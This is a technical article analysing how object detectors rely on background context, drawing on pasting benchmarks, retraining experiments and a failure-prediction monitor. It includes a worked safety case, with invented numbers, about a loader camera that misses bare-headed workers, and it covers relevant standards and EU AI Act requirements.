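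Artificial backgrounds caused smaller increases:

| Background | Mean change in misses | Range over the five detectors | Mean change in false detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colour | +13.3% | −2.7% to +42.6% | −41.4% |
| Gradient | +19.6% | +6.2% to +51.3% | −36.8% |
| Low-frequency noise | +32.4% | +10.8% to +67.1% | −52.2% |

This test does not show that a blank wall causes fewer additional misses than a real scene. It used all 4,952 photographs and kept all of their objects, so a detector could still use a plate to recognize the fork beside it. Photographs with many objects also tend to include small ones that detectors miss anyway, so the same number of additional misses is a smaller percentage increase. When Zlotnikov and colleagues used natural backgrounds for these photographs and scored one random object in each, misses rose by between 23.5% and 71.8%, compared with 90% to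 227% in the main test.

YOLO26M missed slightly fewer objects on plain-coloured backgrounds than in the original photographs. Zlotnikov and colleagues say that this case still clearly shows suppression, but only the number of boxes fell, and fewer false detections can explain that.

### Why average precision hides the misses

Faster R-CNN's misses more than tripled, while its AP fell by only 11%. This can happen because AP combines missed and false detections, and false detections fell while misses rose. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 objects and makes 30 false detections, which gives it a precision of 90 / 120, or 75%. If its misses and false detections change in the same proportions as Faster R-CNN's, it finds about 67 objects and makes about 17 false detections, so its precision rises to about 79%. The higher precision offsets part of the lost recall, and an AP of 0.70 might fall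 only to 0.62.

AP would also have ranked the detectors differently. Deformable DETR had the smallest increase in misses but the second-largest loss of AP, while Faster R-CNN had the largest increase in misses but the second-smallest loss of AP. Some of this disagreement may come from different starting rates. Still, comparing the detectors by AP would not have shown that one of them missed three times as many objects as before.

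Zlotnikov and colleagues make a similar point with COCO-O, an older test set that contains COCO classes in unusual forms such as paintings and cartoons. The five detectors all lost about half of their mAP on it (49.6% to 50.8%), but their misses on the new backgrounds increased by 23.5% to 71.8%. This comparison is weaker because a cartoon changes the object as well as its surroundings, which alone could explain the different results.

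### Missing boxes or low scores

A detector can miss an object because it gave the right box a low score or because it produced no suitable box. Developers can fix the first problem by lowering the confidence threshold, but not the second. To tell these cases apart, Zlotnikov and colleagues looked for candidate boxes, meaning boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.01. They calculated how the new background changed the share of objects with a candidate and, for objects that had one on both backgrounds, how it changed the confidence of the best candidate.

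| NPMI of class and scene | Change in objects with a candidate | Change in the candidate's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

If 96 of 100 objects had a candidate in the original photographs, only about 74 would have one on the least typical backgrounds. Among objects that kept a candidate, a confidence of 0.80 would fall only to 0.77. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar surroundings mainly prevent candidates from forming. Gradually lowering the confidence threshold to 0.01 recovered some missed objects but left a substantial gap.

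The evidence is convincing that a lower threshold will not recover most of these objects, but less convincing about why the detectors miss them. A box whose confidence drops from 0.30 to 0.005 counts as missing and is left out of the confidence column, although its problem is a low score. This matters especially for the transformer detectors, which normally output a fixed number of boxes per image and score most of them near zero. A box in slightly the wrong place, with an IoU of 0.45, also counts as missing.

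The pattern does not hold for artificial backgrounds either. On noise, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 8.4% and the confidence by 6.3%. On plain colours, they fell by 2.8% and 3.0%, so lower confidence was at least as much of a problem as missing candidates. Small objects were most affected by noise, with 22.0% fewer of them getting a candidate.

### Why typical scenes were not the best

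The detectors did best when the scene was moderately typical of the object and worse at both ends of the scale, although one would expect detection to improve steadily as the scene becomes more typical. The table above shows the same pattern, with the smallest loss of candidates for pairings that occur slightly less often than chance would predict.

Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest different causes for the results in untypical and very typical scenes. An untypical scene gives the detector few helpful cues. In a very typical scene, the detector may rely on a particular arrangement, size and lighting, which a pasted object does not match. They compare this reliance to overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too narrowly.

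Zlotnikov and colleagues then looked for the same curve in unaltered photographs. They used a scene classifier to label each of the 4,952 COCO photographs, which gave an NPMI score for 36,335 objects in their real surroundings. They then sorted the objects by score into five equal groups. The middle group again had the best results. The least typical group had 29% to 66% more misses than the middle group, and the most typical group had 8% to 23% more. Pasting cannot fully explain the curve, since it also appears in these unaltered photographs.

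However, the five groups contain different objects, which may explain much of the curve. Common classes can't get very high NPMI scores. If people appear in 30% of all photographs, then even a scene category that always includes people and makes up 0.3% of the collection scores only log 3.33 / log 333, or 0.21. People are by far the most common objects in COCO, so they probably make up much of the middle groups, while rarer classes make up the groups at either end. The most typical scenes may also show more objects of the class at a smaller size, such as books in a library or boats in a harbour, and detectors often miss small objects. Ruling out these explanations would require drawing a separate curve for each class and comparing objects of similar size.

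The pasting test is better in this respect because each object appears on 30 backgrounds, but people still cannot reach the top of the scale. The choice of backgrounds may also have affected the results at that end. A typical kitchen photograph contains cups, bottles and chairs, so one without any detectable object is unusual. It is still scored as typical, although most of the objects usually found there are missing.

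The decline in typical scenes also did not appear when Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced NPMI with a simpler score, how often the class and the scene occur together. As this score increased, AP rose and then levelled off. Averaged over all values of this score, three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than in the original photographs. The simpler score has its own bias towards common classes, but because the two scores give different results, the decline in typical scenes is much less certain than the decline in untypical ones.

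### Could the pasting itself cause the misses?

A pasted object often looks wrong. It may have a thin fringe of the old background around its edge, be too bright for the new scene, or have an unnaturally sharp outline. Zlotnikov and colleagues reduced these problems by trimming the edge, softening it over about two pixels, adjusting the object's brightness by up to 15% to match the new scene, and blurring the object very slightly.

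They also repeated the test with five versions of this process, from raw cutting and pasting to much heavier trimming and blurring. The number of misses changed, but the curve relating misses to NPMI kept its shape. This is good evidence that sharp edges and coloured fringes do not produce the curve.

The five versions also don't add a shadow, correct the direction of the light, or match the object's size and viewing angle to the scene. With any of them, the upper body of a person photographed behind a table may float above a lawn. A detector might miss this person because the lower half of the body is missing and no object in the new picture hides it.

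The most direct way to check whether pasting itself causes misses would be to paste each object back into its own photograph with the same process. The closest available test moved objects to another place in the same photograph and filled the gap they left. Misses stayed about the same for YOLO26M (−0.2%) but rose by 40.7% for Faster R-CNN. Some of this increase may come from the new position, but it suggests that editing could account for part of Faster R-CNN's 227% increase on new backgrounds. The result for YOLO26M is easier to trust because its misses rose by 158.6% on new backgrounds but hardly changed when objects moved within the same photograph.

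### Which classes suffer most

Zlotnikov and colleagues break their results down by object size but not by class, so the benchmark results cannot show whether a new background harms the detection of sinks more than that of giraffes. Their appendix lists the 30 classes in the main test, and they recommend that other testers break results down by category.

The 30 classes in the main test also omit several of the most interesting ones. Zlotnikov and colleagues left out food and small accessories, including pizza, the example that illustrates the score. They also left out skis, surfboards, frisbees and baseball gloves, which had all shown signs of reliance on context in other studies. The test with several objects per photograph includes all 80 classes, but its results are also averages.

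Sinks are among the 30 classes, so they can be used to test whether detectors rely on the faucet to find a sink, which *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* did not test. Its average saliency map for sinks highlighted the faucet, which the COCO annotators had not counted as part of the sink. Cutting a sink out along its COCO outline should therefore leave the faucet behind. The benchmark's images probably already include many sinks without faucets, and counting how many of these the detectors miss would only require sorting the existing results by class. The cutout also removes the worktop and the wall, so isolating the faucet's effect would require a second set of images with the faucet pasted back.

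No one appears to have measured whether the classes with the most heat outside the box are also the ones that detectors miss most often on new backgrounds. A tester could measure the heat on the original photographs and the misses on the altered ones, using the same detector, and then compare classes at similar object sizes. A reliable ranking would need more photographs of the rarer classes, because the main test has an average of only 36 original photographs per class, and pasting one sink onto 30 backgrounds still tests only one sink.

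In *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) measured how much a detector relies on the background to find each class of object in driving scenes. They trained a two-stage detector on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. They then set the network's internal features to zero wherever the image showed a certain kind of background, and compared the share of objects the detector found before and after. Without the road features, it found 65% of the cars instead of 76%. Most of the eight classes depended more on the road than on any other background, and the effect on vehicles was larger when they were small in the image.

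Features near the boundary between a vehicle and the road contain information from both, so erasing the road features may also erase some evidence of the wheels. Son and colleagues noticed that detections tended to depend most on whichever background filled the most pixels, so some of the drop may reflect how much of the image they erased. Erasing an equally large area of something else next to the car would help separate these effects.

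In a set of 200 KITTI photographs, erasing the vegetation caused the largest reported drop, 44 points for trains. For buses, the drop was 11 points without the sky and 5 without vegetation. But the set contains only 18 trains and 19 buses, so the 44-point drop amounts to about eight trains and the 11-point drop to about two buses.

Trains also did worst in artificial fog. The AP of the detector trained on clear Cityscapes images fell from 25.9 to 9.2 for trains, compared with a fall from 40.1 to 35.4 for people. Fog hides the object as well as its surroundings, and the train figures come from just 23 trains, each shown in several densities of fog. Trains were also among the classes most affected by the corner patch of Saha and colleagues. Each of these samples is too small to establish that trains are a weak class, but together they are a good reason to test more trains.

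### Retraining with altered images

If detectors miss objects because their training images rarely show those objects in other surroundings, adding images that do should help. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training photographs plus about 11,000 altered ones. They trained eight versions, each with one kind of change: a natural, plain, gradient or noise background, or an object shrunk, enlarged, rotated or moved. They compared these with a version retrained on the ordinary photographs alone.

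On 990 unaltered photographs, the versions trained with natural backgrounds or changed objects scored 1.1 to 2.6 points higher in AP and missed 8.9 to 21.1% fewer objects. Misses fell from 12.3 per 100 photographs to between 9.7 and 11.2, with 10.1 for natural backgrounds. Training with artificial backgrounds worked about as well, and the version trained with noise had the fewest misses, at 9.6. When Saha and colleagues trained YOLOv2 with objects pasted into other scenes, its mAP on clean photographs fell by 11 points. Altered images made up only about 9% of the training set here, which may be why they did not lower accuracy.

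The better AP and the fewer misses per photograph are not independent evidence, because the two values add up to exactly 1 for every version in the detailed results (for example, 0.877 and 0.123 without altered images). This would happen if the calculation scored one object per photograph and ignored false detections.

The retrained versions also output 22% to 36% more boxes than the original version. The original found 87.7 objects per 100 photographs, so it output at least that many boxes, and a 22% increase adds at least 19 more. At most 2.7 of these additional boxes can be newly found objects of the kind that the test scored. The rest could be correct detections of other objects or false alarms. Retraining may therefore have made the detector output boxes on weaker evidence without making it better at recognizing objects. To check this, one could lower the original version's confidence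 threshold until it outputs as many boxes as the retrained versions, and then compare the misses.

Training on images with new natural backgrounds raised the relative AP on such images (the share of the clean AP that the detector keeps) from 0.346 to 0.385. Training on other kinds of altered image raised it to at most 0.358. These low values are puzzling because YOLO26M kept 93% of its AP in the main test on natural backgrounds. The description of the retraining does not explain this difference, although the retraining results for shrunken, enlarged, rotated and moved objects agree closely with the main ones. It is therefore hard to judge how much of the original problem with backgrounds the training fixed.

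Zlotnikov and colleagues also claim that training with new backgrounds raises relative AP under other changes by 11.3 points. However, they averaged the retrained detector's results over only the four geometric changes, while the ordinary detector's average also included the new backgrounds, on which it did very badly. Over the four geometric changes alone, the retrained detector averages 0.880 and the ordinary one 0.872, a gain of less than one point.

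Son and colleagues tried a simpler change to the training images, blanking out random patches. The detector then depended less on particular backgrounds, and its mAP rose from 51.2 to 53.6 in fog and from 63.2 to 64.2 in clear weather. Another method, which adapted the detector using foggy images, also improved detection in fog but made the detector depend more on the background. Better results in new conditions therefore do not show that a detector relies less on context.

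Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025), in *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, suggest that context bias may come from pooling, the step in which a network merges neighbouring features into one. They pool the object and the background separately, and report more robust detection under changed conditions. But their method needs the outlines of the objects as an additional input, so a detector in use would depend on another program to find them first.

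## Deciding how far to rely on a detector where safety is at stake

A loader in a works yard reverses many times a day, and workers often walk behind it. Suppose a company wants to fit the loader with a camera and a detector that stops it when a person is in the way. The detector finds 96.1% of the workers in the company's test photographs, and the company requires 95%. But the saliency maps are hottest on the workers' helmets. The engineers now have to find out whether the detector would miss people without helmets, and what to do if it would. (This example uses invented numbers.)

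### Maps of workers found and workers missed

The engineers need saliency maps of the workers the detector missed as well as those it found. Nearly everyone in the yard wears a helmet, so the successful detections include few bare heads, and a map of a helmeted worker does not show what the detector would use to find someone without a helmet. If it found some bare-headed workers, their maps may highlight the vest or the shoulders. D-RISE can also map the missed workers, although these maps may reflect only weak responses.

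Measuring the heat in the saliency maps is more reliable than looking at a few of them. Suppose the helmet fills 4% of a worker's box on average but contains 28% of the box's heat. The heat on the helmet is then seven times as dense as the average for the box. The engineers should calculate the same figure for a piece of the vest of the same size. They should also check that the pattern disappears when they randomise the detector's weights.

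Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, trained YOLOv8 to find people and a robot's gripper in a real industrial workspace shared by a person and a robotic arm. In their published example, the D-RISE map of a person highlighted the head. The faces in these images are blurred for anonymity. If they were blurred before training, the detector may have learned to treat the blur as a sign of a person.

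The study used 96 photographs, 18 of them for testing, and measured the quality of the saliency maps. One of its scores, D-Deletion, is a deletion score (lower is better) that counts only boxes of the same class that still overlap the original box. Without the overlap requirement, a second worker elsewhere in the picture could keep the score high after the first had disappeared.

| Method | Person | Gripper | Average |
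|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.048 |
| RISE | 0.124 | 0.006 | 0.065 |
| D-RISE | 0.082 | 0.006 | 0.044 |

LIME hides regions of similar colour and fits a simple model to the effect on the detector's output. D-RISE had the best average score of the three methods, and Andres and colleagues conclude that it consistently outperforms the other two, but LIME scored better for people. The difference may be due to chance because there were so few test images, but a company concerned with detecting people should still choose its mapping method by the results for people.

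The standard YOLOv8 software also outputs only the most likely class for each box, so the researchers left class similarity out of the D-RISE score. If a mask made the detector label a person as a gripper, this score would not fall as long as the box and its confidence stayed the same. The engineers in the yard would therefore need to check the labels separately.

Andres and colleagues did not cover people's heads and count how many people the detector then missed, so their maps do not show whether the detector needed the head. They acknowledge that their datasets were small (a second one, of battery assembly, had only 7 images) and that they tested only YOLOv8. Map quality varied between four sizes of YOLOv8 without a clear pattern, so a company that switches to a smaller version to save computing time should make new maps.

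### A hypothesis that a test can refute

A testable hypothesis would be that, in daylight and at a distance of 3 to 15 metres, the detector misses bare-headed workers at least 10 percentage points more often than the same workers in helmets. "The detector looks at helmets" is too vague to test. The engineers should write the hypothesis down before they see the results, and test the detector at the confidence threshold that the loader will use.

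Comparing existing photographs of people with and without helmets would not be enough to show whether the detector relies on helmets. Those without helmets may be visitors who also lack a reflective vest, or drivers half hidden by a cab door, and the detector could miss them for either of these reasons. It might also rely on the head, with or without a helmet, in which case removing the helmet would make little difference.

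### Bare-headed workers and empty helmets

To separate these explanations, the engineers photograph 40 volunteers at ten positions each, once with a helmet and once without. The loader is parked, and the volunteers keep the same clothes and pose. This gives 400 pairs of photographs:

| | Found without helmet | Missed without helmet |
|---|---|---|
| Found with helmet | 238 | 154 |
| Missed with helmet | 2 | 6 |

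The detector found the worker in 392 of the 400 photographs with helmets (98%) and 240 of the 400 without (60%). The result differed within 156 pairs, and in 154 of these the detector found only the worker with the helmet. If helmets made no difference, the 156 pairs would split about evenly. The engineers should still check that the gap appears for most of the volunteers, because ten photographs of one person with unusual hair are not ten independent tests.

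The engineers then apply the equal-area test proposed for hidden legs to the photographs of helmeted workers. They make three copies of each photograph and place a cover of the same area on the helmet in one, on the vest in another and on the ground beside the worker in the third. Suppose the detector misses 150 workers with covered helmets, 20 with covered vests and 12 with the cover beside them. The cover's size and artificial look alone cannot explain such a large difference. If covering the vest had also caused 150 misses, the detector would be sensitive to any small obstruction, and collecting photographs of bare-headed workers would not solve the problem.

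A few more photographs could show which property of the helmet the detector relies on. If it easily finds workers in woollen hats of the same yellow, it probably uses the colour. If it finds workers in dark helmets but not those in yellow hats, it more likely uses the shape. This affects the fix, since a detector that relies on yellow would also miss visitors in white helmets.

Finally, the engineers photograph 200 helmets without workers, hanging on hooks or lying on seats, and 200 yellow buckets of similar size in the same places. The detector reports a person for 70 of the helmets and 4 of the buckets, so a helmet alone is often enough to trigger a detection. These false alarms are a problem in themselves, because a driver whose loader keeps stopping for no reason may switch the system off. Only the paired photographs show that the detector misses bare-headed workers. The false alarms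 alone do not show this, because the detector could also recognise people by other features.

### Why the overall recall looked acceptable

The company's original test contained 2,000 workers, 100 of them bare-headed. For simplicity, suppose the detector had the same recall in each group as in the paired photographs.

| Workers | Number | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With helmet | 1,900 | 1,862 | 38 | 98.0% |
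| Bare-headed | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60.0% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,922 | 78 | 96.1% |

The overall recall is the average of the two groups, weighted by their share of the workers:

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.961

Bare-headed workers made up 5% of the test but more than half of the misses. If only 3% of the workers had been bare-headed, the detector could have missed every one of them and still passed, with an overall recall of 0.97 × 0.98, or 95.06%.

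The company should therefore require 95% recall separately for bare-headed workers and for any other group that the maps or earlier accidents give reason to suspect, such as crouching people. The test also has to include enough people in each group. With 60 of 100 found, the true recall for bare-headed workers could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 69%, which is clearly too low. It takes more care to show that a repaired detector is good enough, because a few successes could be luck.

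If the true recall were exactly 95%, the chance of finding n workers in a row would be 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which falls below 5% at n = 59. Finding 59 out of 59 bare-headed workers therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the detector's recall is above 95%. Showing a recall above 99% with the same confidence would require finding 299 out of 299. Any miss raises the number needed. The calculation also assumes independent cases, so 59 frames from a video of one worker would not be enough.

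### How often it happens in the yard

Recall for bare-headed workers matters more if they are often behind the loader. People can estimate how often by watching a random sample of the yard's video and counting them. Counting only the workers that the detector found would give too low a figure, because the detector misses so many bare-headed workers. If 5% of workers are bare-headed, they would make up only 3.1% of the detections (0.030 / 0.961).

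Suppose a worker is behind the reversing loader 10,000 times a year. The worker is bare-headed in 500 of these cases, and the detector misses the worker in 200 of them. It also misses the worker in 190 of the 9,500 cases where the worker wears a helmet. Most of these misses would not lead to an injury, because the driver may see the worker or the worker may step aside, but the company is buying the detector for the times when neither happens.

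An average over the year can hide times of greater risk. If 20% of workers are bare-headed at the start of a shift, overall recall at that time is only 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 90.4%. Workers rarely fall and lose their helmets, but when they do, it is one of the times when stopping the loader matters most.

The detector has several chances to find each worker, since the camera records many frames as the loader approaches. These frames are not independent, because a bare-headed worker is bare-headed in all of them. The detector will therefore probably miss such a worker in ten successive frames more often than once in 10,000 approaches (0.4<sup>10</sup>), the rate expected if the frames were independent. The engineers should use complete video sequences to measure how often the detector finds the worker early enough for the loader to stop.

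### Retrain, restrict, add a sensor or reject

The table compares some of the company's options by the expected number of misses per year.

| Option | Bare-headed workers missed | Helmeted workers missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the detector as it is | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| Retrain it | 50 | 285 | 335 |
| Reduce the bare-headed share to 0.5% | 20 | 199 | 219 |
| Add an independent sensor that misses 10% | 20 | 19 | 39 |

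The retrained detector in this example has a recall of 90% for bare-headed workers and 97% for the others. Retraining can harm the easier group, as it apparently did when Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested a YOLOv12 detector that had been trained further on street scenes. Overall recall rises only from 96.1% to about 96.7%, although misses of bare-headed workers fall by three quarters. The detector still fails the requirement of 95% recall for each group. The engineers also need new volunteers for the second test, because the detector might recognise the people it was trained on.

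Restricting use would mean running the loader only where a gate or a supervisor keeps out people without helmets. In the table, this reduces misses of bare-headed workers to 20 a year without changing the detector. But it depends on people following the rule, and the detector would still be just as likely to miss anyone who got in without a helmet or lost theirs inside. A lower speed limit would help in these cases too, because the driver would have more time to react.

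A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons than the camera. Radar does not depend on the colour of a helmet, whereas a second camera detector trained on the same photographs might miss the same people. Radio tags would be useful on vests but not on helmets, because the bare-headed workers whom the camera tends to miss would have no tag. If the camera missed 40% of bare-headed workers and the second sensor independently missed 10%, together they would find 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 96%. If the second sensor missed half of those that the camera missed, they would find only 80%.

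With these numbers, the company should not let the loader depend on the detector alone. It could use the camera and radar together, while keeping the speed limit and the helmet rule, if a test with bare-headed workers confirmed the 96%. If no second sensor were available, the detector might still serve as an extra warning for a driver who remains responsible for looking, but the company should reject it for a loader without a driver.

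### Warning that the detector may have missed someone

Another option is a monitor that runs alongside the detector and warns when the detector has probably missed a person. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) present such a monitor, KGFP, in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They built it for YOLOv8 and trained it on COCO photographs of people, labelling a photograph unsafe if the detector had missed at least one person and safe otherwise.

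KGFP compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general image model trained on unlabeled photographs. Two small networks convert the features into two lists of 64 numbers, one for each model. The safety score is the cosine similarity between the lists, the same measure D-RISE uses to compare class probabilities.

Training raises the score for safe photographs and lowers it for unsafe ones. In use, the monitor accepts a photograph if the score is above 0.843 and otherwise raises an alarm. Zimmermann and colleagues set this threshold so that 5% of safe photographs in a separate validation set would cause a false alarm.

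In 2,693 test photographs, the detector found 64.3% of all people. In the photographs that KGFP accepted, the detector found 84.5%. Rejecting photographs at random would have left the figure at about 64.3%, and a monitor that used only DINO's features raised it to 69.1%.

However, KGFP does not find any of the missed people. Recall rises because the monitor removes difficult photographs from the calculation, and the system still has to respond to them, for example by stopping the loader. Zimmermann and colleagues do not state how many photographs the monitor rejected. The 5% false positive rate covers only safe photographs, so the overall share of alarms could be higher. If 40 of 100 photographs were unsafe and the monitor caught 28 of them, it would also reject 3 of the 60 safe ones, giving 31 alarms. Even among accepted photographs, the detector missed 15.5% of people.

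Some of the improvement may come from rejecting photographs of crowds. If a detector finds each person independently with a probability of 90%, it finds everyone in a photograph of ten people only 35% of the time. A monitor could therefore do fairly well just by estimating how many people are present. Comparing KGFP with a monitor that only counts people would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

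The monitor was less useful on unfamiliar images. For rain, snow and fog, recall among accepted photographs rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over these and five kinds of artwork, such as cartoons and tattoos, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion claims 85% recall on new kinds of images as well, but its results contradict this. Bad weather is common in a works yard, so the small gain in rain, snow and fog is more relevant there than the larger gain on familiar images.

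The study also did not test groups such as bare-headed workers or measure the monitor's response time, although running a second large network adds a significant delay. Before using KGFP, the company should count how many of the 160 missed bare-headed volunteers it flags. If it flags only 40, the monitor does little to correct this weakness, even if it performs well on average.

### A known condition that the design left out

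On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and it discarded her previous movements each time the classification changed. Its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators had occasionally seen people do so. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's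 inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed. The crash shows why a company should test ordinary conditions on its own site, and why adding sensors is not enough if the system misinterprets their data. However, the investigation did not involve explanation maps, and the crash is not an example of a camera detector missing an object or relying on the wrong part of an image.

### What the standards and the EU AI Act require

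ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that can occur even when no part is broken, because a function's specification or performance is inadequate. A detector that works as designed but misses people without helmets creates a hazard of this kind. The standard requires developers to identify conditions that trigger such hazards, evaluate the known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses safety-related errors of AI components in road vehicles, including errors that arise from training data. Neither document requires explanation maps. Both are written for road vehicles, but developers of a loader that never leaves the yard can follow the same reasoning.

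The EU AI Act sets requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 9 requires providers to identify and manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including measures against inputs designed to cause errors, such as adversarial patches. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe known circumstances that affect accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. Where these articles apply, a provider that knows its detector often misses bare-headed workers would have to state this in the instructions.

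Article 13 also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but it does not specifically require saliency maps. The yard's manager would learn more about when to rely on the detector from a table of recall with and without helmets than from a heat map.

These articles do not apply directly to cars. Under the Act, the EU must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes further rules for approving vehicles. A detector that stops a loader is probably a safety component, but the Digital Omnibus, the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, also amended the EU's machinery regulation (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The loader's supplier would therefore have to check the amended machinery rules to find out which requirements apply directly.

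The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the Act's list of product laws, and from 2 December 2027 to separately listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. A system on the market before the relevant date will come under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A detector with a known weakness could therefore stay in use without meeting the new requirements, although other safety laws would still apply.

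Some transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but they concern matters such as chatbots and artificially generated images, not a detector's recall. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) adds that European standards for the high-risk requirements are still to come. Once the EU publishes references to these standards in its Official Journal, providers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. Following an ISO standard does not by itself give a provider this presumption.

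### Maps as evidence and as reassurance

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Maps can contribute by suggesting tests that nobody had planned. Without them, the company might have accepted the loader's detector at 96.1% and never photographed a bare-headed volunteer. The faucet above the sink was a similar discovery. Maps can also help engineers investigate a miss, for example by suggesting that the detector responded to an empty helmet on a fence instead of the worker beside it.

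Andres and colleagues argue that companies hesitate to use detectors where errors could injure people because nobody can see how the detectors reach their results, and that explanations can help users trust them. But more trust is only desirable if the detector deserves it. A detector that responds to the helmet, like the one in the yard, would still produce a map with heat on the person's head. That map looks sensible, and a manager might well approve the detector after seeing it.

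A simple calculation shows how little such a map may reveal. Suppose the engineers think there is a 20% chance that the detector misses many bare-headed workers. Heat on the head is likely whether or not it has this weakness, say with a probability of 90% if it does and 80% if it does not. After seeing the map, they should put the chance of the weakness at

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.22

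The map has raised their estimate very slightly, although most people would find the map reassuring. A direct test is far more informative. If the detector found only 60% of bare-headed workers, the chance of it finding 59 in a row would be less than one in a trillion.
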